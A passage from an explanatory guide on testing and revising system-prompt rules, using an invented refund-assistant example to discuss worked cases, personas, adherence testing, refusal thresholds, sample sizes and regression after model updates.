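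All these figures are invented. No published experiment seems to run the same prompt many times with and without its reasons and then compare how often the model's answers agree with each other in new cases. In DRIP-R's hard-rule test, a clarified policy scored better than a fixed directive, but the test measured conversation quality and didn't isolate the effect of reasons. Until someone runs that experiment, a writer who adds a reason to a rule should probably also state which prevails when they conflict, for example that the $200 limit applies even when the case looks easy.

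### Choosing and ordering worked cases

Worked cases avoid abstract words like "serious", but a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. In the shop's list, the laptop and the mug differ in price, product and fault, so a model could treat any of these as the deciding factor. A pair that differed only in danger would be more informative, such as a $60 lamp that flickers, which the assistant should replace, and a $60 lamp that gave someone a shock, a case it should hand over. He and colleagues' rewriting method turned a rule about risks to humanity into a demand for a song, which shows how badly a model can generalize from a few examples.

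OpenAI uses few examples in the Model Spec, and they usually involve hard requests near the line between allowed and forbidden behavior. Most show a good and a bad response to the same request. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides the plan, and the bad one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. The example makes clear that a model shouldn't ask users to morally defend a legal business, which an instruction to assume good intentions might not make clear on its own.

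The order of examples can matter as much as their content. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of examples, and even their order, could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. The model tended to give answers that were common in the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. If the shop's last two cases both end in a handover, a similar bias would make its assistant hand over too often.

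Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A" after the examples. They then used the result to correct its answers. In a simplified version, each answer gets the score

corrected score = p(answer | real input) / p(answer | empty input)

Suppose the model gives a 0.60 probability of handing over an empty complaint and a 0.55 probability of handing over a real one. The probabilities of keeping them are 0.40 and 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 for handing over and 0.45/0.40 = 1.13 for keeping, so the correction changes the decision from handing over to keeping. It does so because the real complaint made a handover less likely than the examples alone did.

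This correction reduced the differences between prompts, but an operator can use it only if the provider reveals the model's probabilities. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Qin and colleagues found that examples make newer models less sensitive to the template, but neither experiment shows whether examples make a model give the same answer more often when the same prompt is run again. Examples that contradict an instruction can also make a model abandon the instruction.

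### Do personas steady a model?

Personas are common in system prompts, partly because a model given a consistent character seems likely to behave consistently. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato et al., 2025) reports the largest test of that idea, PERSIST, which gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and collected more than two million responses. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on five-point scales, and reordering the questions alone shifted the scores considerably.

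Detailed persona instructions had mixed effects. Personas with harmful or antisocial traits made scores significantly more variable than the usual helpful assistant did. Reasoning and conversation history also sometimes increased the variation. Because the researchers varied the order and wording of the questions, these results at least partly reflect prompt sensitivity. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' scores were volatile across repeated measurements and changed with the input.

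*Stable Personas* (2026), a later study, gave models personas of high, moderate or low intensity, then used questionnaires to ask the models about themselves and had an observer rate their behavior. The questionnaire answers were much steadier than in earlier findings and stayed stable throughout long conversations, but the observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for high-intensity personas and 2.4 points for moderate ones. Low-intensity personas hardly changed, as they had little intensity to lose. An operator who checks a persona by asking the model about its character could therefore miss changes in its behavior.

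Differences between conversations accounted for only 5.5% of the variance in self-reports and 5.7% in observer ratings. This suggests good repeatability, though the percentages also depend on how much other factors varied in the experiment. Repeatability is compatible with the persona fading on average over the course of a conversation, because two runs could fade at the same speed and still match at every turn.

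The persona's format also mattered. For high-intensity personas, observer ratings fell by 4.0 points when the prompt described the persona in text and by 2.7 points when it used a scale-based format. These figures again measure how far the average fell, not how much repeated runs disagreed.

An older experiment suggests that different personas become more alike as they fade. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had a Mixtral model play fictional characters and measured the values it expressed in conversations of different lengths. As conversations grew longer, the characters became harder to tell apart by how strongly they held a given value, though each character's own ranking of values stayed much the same across contexts. The paper concludes that the characters drifted toward a similar set of values. If the shop gave one assistant a strict persona and another a generous one, a comparable drift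 would make their decisions more alike late in a conversation.

### Professional personas on real tasks

Personality questionnaires reveal little about how well an assistant does its job. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested personas on scientific work, using a public collection of 503 profiles written for AI agents. Each profile opens with a role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", and continues with workflows, tools, common mistakes and reporting standards. The median length is 2,549 words. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 questions from nine sets under five system prompts, and a program checked the answers. The differences below, in percentage points, follow from the comparisons that Kassis reports:

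| System prompt | Average accuracy compared with "You are a helpful assistant" |
|---|---|
| One sentence stating the profession | −0.1 |
| General advice on scientific rigor | +0.3 |
| Full profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 |
| Full profile of the matching profession | −0.6 |

The interval for the matching profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, so it probably made little difference. An unrelated profession did about as well as a matching one. But with matching profiles, the model produced 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens as the baseline, and each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

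When the model worked as an agent, it performed worse with the profile. On 60 bioinformatics problems, with three runs each, it solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. Many of the additional failures came from running out of tokens or time. Each attempt had a budget of 600,000 tokens, and the software resent the profile at every turn. A profile of median length has roughly 4,800 tokens, so over 50 turns it would use 240,000, or two-fifths of the budget. Agents hit the token or time limit in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 of 180 without it. Among first-run attempts that finished within the limits, the success rates were almost identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%.

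The gap between the two prompts was 11.7 points in one run, 18.3 in another and zero in the third. From a single run, a researcher could have concluded that the profile did serious damage or none.

Kassis also repeated 280 of the text questions three times. The profile's advantage over the baseline was 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.94. This standard deviation measures variation in the difference between the two prompts' averages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long profile makes the model's answers more or less repeatable. It does show that a long profile can lower average success on some tasks.

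The profile did make correct answers on the first attempt more likely for one set of questions. The provider's service often dropped requests that used the short baseline prompt, and only 54.0% of the questions got a correct answer on the first attempt, compared with 71.6% with the profile. General advice and unrelated profiles helped about as much, so the cause must be the length or format of the prompt. After retries, accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.4% and 72.2%. An operator who looked only at first attempts could easily have credited the persona with improving the model's accuracy.

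The earlier research on personas that Kassis reviews is divided. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found no systematic gain from personas on factual questions, while other experiments found that describing an expert suited to each question improved the answers. The findings on instructions for a particular procedure are more favorable. Li and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions raise success rates, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) associate them with more stable execution, although an association doesn't establish that the instructions caused the stability. For the refund assistant, these findings favor spelling out the steps of a handover over describing an experienced agent.

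## Testing and revising an instruction

A writer can find some flaws in a rule by reading it, but finding the rest requires running the model with the rule repeatedly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a cycle of defining what counts as acceptable, testing, diagnosing the failures, fixing them and testing again. An example is the refund assistant's original rule, "Resolve refund disputes yourself where possible, and escalate serious cases to a human". The shop's test results below are invented for illustration.

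### Deciding what counts as a pass

Before running any tests, the shop's staff list the outcomes the assistant can reach. It can settle the complaint, hand it to a human, ask the customer a question or refuse. For each test complaint, they mark which outcomes they would accept. If two employees mark different outcomes, the shop has to decide on its policy first, because no wording can make a model follow a policy the shop hasn't chosen.

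The staff collect 40 complaints: 24 ordinary ones, such as late refunds and wrong sizes, and 16 that are borderline under the rule. (Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change.) They also write the end of the rule in three ways that should mean the same thing: "escalate serious cases to a human" (A), "pass serious cases to a human" (B) and "get a human if the customer has a serious complaint" (C). They run each complaint five times with each wording, for a total of 600 runs.

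| Complaints | Adherence, A | Adherence, B | Adherence, C | Self-agreement within a wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ordinary | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 6 with a possible danger | 63% | 60% | 67% | 52% |
| 5 without an order number | 40% | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| 5 angry but trivial | 96% | 92% | 16% | 91% |

Overall adherence is 82%, but this figure doesn't distinguish three different problems. When a product might be dangerous, adherence is about equally low under all three wordings, and runs of the same wording give different results. When the order number is missing, the runs end in several different outcomes. With angry customers, the runs mostly give the same result, but under wording C the assistant treats anger as a sign of a serious complaint. Differences between wordings account for 62% of the variance for angry complaints and less than 1% for those about possibly dangerous products.

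These patterns suggest where to look for a cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Revision to try |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one wording disagree, and so do employees who apply the rule | Ambiguity | Define the term |
| Runs disagree about something the rule doesn't cover | Omission | State the requirement |
| Adherence rises as other lines leave the prompt, whichever they are | Overload | Cut requirements the model meets anyway |
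| Adherence rises when one particular line leaves the prompt | Conflict | State which line wins |
| Runs agree within each wording, but the wordings differ | Surface wording | Keep the wording that works |

To check for overload and conflict, the shop runs wording A without the rest of the system prompt. Adherence on the dangerous products rises only from 63% to 67%, so the other lines are probably not the cause. The table is a rough guide, since causes can overlap and some produce almost no variation. For example, the airline agents in Cao's study kept misreading an ambiguous compensation clause.

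### Revising on fresh complaints

The shop's new rule reads: "Look up the order first, and ask for the order number if you can't find it. Hand over any complaint that mentions injury, fire, electric shock or damage to other belongings. Settle all others yourself, however angry the customer is."

The staff then write 40 new complaints of the same kinds to test the revision. They wrote it while looking at the old complaints, so it may fit those too closely. Some of the original failures were also due to chance, so the complaints that failed would tend to do better on a second try even if the rule hadn't changed.

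They also test every kind of complaint, including those that caused no trouble before. Commey's tests of two small models, with 30 cases per task, show why. Prompts that were stricter about output format helped the models extract data from text. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of cases one model passed fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a different task, which required answering from supplied documents with citations.

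The shop's results, averaged over three wordings of each version of the rule, are as follows. Each cell gives adherence, then self-agreement.

| Complaints | Original rule | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98%, 97% | 98%, 97% | 97%, 94% |
| Possible danger | 63%, 52% | 83%, 100% | 94%, 89% |
| No order number | 40%, 35% | 96%, 92% | 97%, 95% |
| Angry but trivial | 68%, 91% | 97%, 95% | 96%, 92% |

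The second version's results look good overall, but all its failures in the danger group come from one complaint, about a baby's cot with screws that keep working loose. Nobody has been hurt and nothing on the list applies, so the assistant keeps the complaint in all 15 runs. This behavior is stable but wrong, whereas the vague word "serious" might have led the assistant to call a human in some runs.

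Adding "loose screws" to the list would fix only the cot complaint. The third version instead adds "or that involves an item that could hurt someone if the customer keeps using it", and the staff test it on another 40 complaints. Adherence in the danger group rises while self-agreement falls, because the instruction again requires judgment. An automated rewriter that optimized only for self-agreement would have stopped at the second version.

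### When a clearer rule only moves the threshold

With the third version, the assistant needlessly hands over 3% of ordinary complaints, up from 1%. It may have become better at recognizing danger, or it may just be handing over more complaints of every kind.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* separates these possibilities for refusals. With H as the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, F as the share of safe requests it refuses, and z as the function that converts a share to a position on the normal curve,

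d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model separates unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. The study used three versions of each prompt. From the vaguest version to the most detailed, the average c across 13 models fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while the average d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain. With the most detailed version, a model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, but also 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%.

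The three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is less certain for them. The automated labels are also imperfect, matching a human's on 69% of the 105 responses checked from those models.

The same formulas apply to handovers. Between the shop's second and third versions, c falls from about 0.7 to 0.2, while d′ rises only from 3.3 to 3.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a greater readiness to call a human. This change may still be worthwhile, since a needless handover takes a few minutes and a collapsing cot could injure a child, but the shop would not see the increase in needless handovers if it tested only dangerous products.

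### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 60 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs. The limit is approximately 3/n for n runs, a formula known as the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic warning that zero observed events don't prove zero risk. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the exact formula to a system that converts text into engineering models. All 604 test cases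 succeeded, so the upper limit on the failure rate was about 0.5%.

Comparing two wordings takes more runs than most people expect. A tester needs about 430 independent runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% adherence at the usual 5% significance level.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet. Suppose the assistant always fails on one kind of complaint, which makes up a tenth of all complaints, and handles the rest correctly. A tester who picks one complaint at random and runs it 60 times will see no failures 90% of the time, but will learn almost nothing about how the assistant handles other complaints. If the tester instead picks 60 different complaints at random and runs each once, they will all pass only 0.2% of the time.

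Most tests fall between these extremes. If *s* scenarios get *r* runs each, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios, then for estimating the average adherence rate the test is worth about

s × r / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

independent runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. Under the shop's second version, the five dangerous products other than the cot passed all 75 runs, which seems to put the failure rate below 4%. With those values of ρ, the 75 runs are worth only 5 to 8 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 31% to 44%.

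For a fixed number of model calls, testing new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. On a knowledge benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Using model calls for more questions and prompt versions roughly halved the error.

Some repeats are still necessary, because one run per scenario can't reveal run-to-run variation. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), two runs per question gave scores with a reliability of 0.80 on four small models, and three gave 0.90. But those models were consistently right or consistently wrong on many of the questions, which raises reliability. A tester could start by running many scenarios three to five times each, then add runs for the scenarios with mixed outcomes.

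### What survey pretesting offers

Survey researchers have tested draft questions for decades. Saris (2012), in *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions*, compares 13 procedures, some based on personal judgment and others on statistical models. People can judge whether a question measures what the researcher intends, and statistical models can measure the effect of the question's form. Saris recommends starting with judgment, because improving the form of a question is a waste of time if it asks about the wrong thing.

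**Expert review** is the cheapest method. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) found that expert ratings alone explained 36% of the variation in answer accuracy. Researchers have also used expert review on model instructions. For DRIP-R, for example, an expert picked out ambiguous return requests, though a model answered many of them consistently.

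In cognitive interviews, people explain how they understood a question and reached their answer. The interviews alone explained only 7% of the variation in Maitland's data, but 41% when combined with expert review. A tester could similarly ask a model what it takes "serious" to mean. Camassa and Shiller did something close to this by reading models' reasoning, which didn't always match the answer that followed. A model's explanation can suggest a cause, but the tester still has to check it against what the model does.

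Researchers have tested instructions most often with **split-sample tests**, which compare wordings across random groups, as Fowler did with the butter question. The study of refusals above used this method. With a model, the tester can use the same scenarios for every wording, so differences between groups of people don't affect the results. But Haase and colleagues warn that many published comparisons with one run per prompt may reflect only sampling noise.

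**Prediction from coded features** needs no new answers once someone has built the prediction model, as with SQP. In *The Impact of Parenthetical Phrases on Interviewers' and Respondents' Processing*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016) coded 23 health questions in 355 telephone interviews. They found that each extra word raised the odds of a respondent having trouble by 7%, though the long questions were also complex in other ways. In similar studies of instructions, Xie and colleagues looked for words associated with robust prompts, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which of two conflicting rules one Llama model would follow. Neither group predicted how often repeated runs of a new instruction would agree.

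These methods often contradict each other. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, applied several of them to 15 questions. The experts tended to rate questions worse when SQP predicted higher quality, with a correlation of 0.61 in the wrong direction. Interviews exposed one of the two questions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but no method exposed the other.

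One of the damaged questions asked whether local people help "other people" instead of "their neighbors". Answers to this vaguer version correlated at 0.55 between two surveys five weeks apart, compared with 0.45 for the original. If a text seems vague to a reader, that is a reason to test it, but the reader's impression can't replace the test.

### Asking instead of rewriting

The assistant could also ask when a case is unclear, but models seldom do this on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones, found that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *ClarEval* (2026) found that coding agents in single-turn tests most often fail by silently assuming a likely reading, for instance that to "clean up" the data means to delete incomplete entries.

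*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system prompt can change how a model handles ambiguous requests. GPT-5.4 received such requests for facts, database queries and charts. A simulated user could answer its questions only from a fixed list of preferences that settled the intended meaning. The researchers compared no guidance, an instruction to always ask, and a prompt they tuned with a coding assistant, which reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. The tuned prompt told the model to ask only about real ambiguities, to put all its questions in one message and to treat each answer as final.

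Averaged over the three tasks, the results per conversation were:

| | No guidance | Always ask | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 66.4% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Wrong assumptions | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Repeated questions | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Turns | 1.86 | 3.28 | 2.05 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 29.3% | 23.9% | 38.8% |

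The instruction to always ask halved the wrong assumptions but produced long, repetitive conversations. The tuned prompt did best overall, though more than 60% of its conversations still had a fault. Over five reruns, the share of conversations without faults had a standard deviation of 2.8 points within a task, so the gain of 9.5 points is probably real, but the small gain in accuracy may not be. These averages over whole test sets don't show whether the model asked about the same requests each time.

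Every request in the test was ambiguous, and both prompts told the model so. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tuned prompt would make the model ask needless questions when a request is clear. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested data science agents on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. A permissive prompt made agents ask often on both kinds, while a conservative one suppressed useful questions along with useless ones. As with the refusals, the wording changed how readily agents asked but did not make them much better at telling when to ask.

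The assistant can ask a customer for missing facts, such as whether the heater is still plugged in, but the customer cannot tell it what the shop means by "serious". To fill that gap in the policy, the shop must revise the rule or the assistant must ask the staff.

### Retesting after a change

A rule that passed its tests can fail after a model update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. Testers look for broken constraints, not changes in the output's wording. The shop therefore needs two sets of complaints, a fresh one to judge a revision and a fixed one to detect drift.

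Testers need to check individual answers as well as the average score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six model updates on six benchmarks and found that individual answers can get worse even when average accuracy rises. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which answers would get worse, so testers have to rerun the cases.

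The prompt also affects how many correct outputs a model update breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. For nearly all model families, a prompt based on a detailed rubric led to far more newly wrong judgments after an update than a simpler prompt did. Returning to the old version after a successful upgrade could break more cases than the upgrade had.

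Run-to-run variation can look like drift. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may have caused the failure, but ordinary variation could produce the same result.

Suppose the model follows the rule 90% of the time on each of 40 of the shop's complaints, and an update doesn't change that rate. If the shop runs each complaint five more times, the model will break the rule at least twice on about three of them by chance. Before rewriting the rule, the shop should run those three another 20 or 30 times, and do the same on the old version if the provider still offers it.
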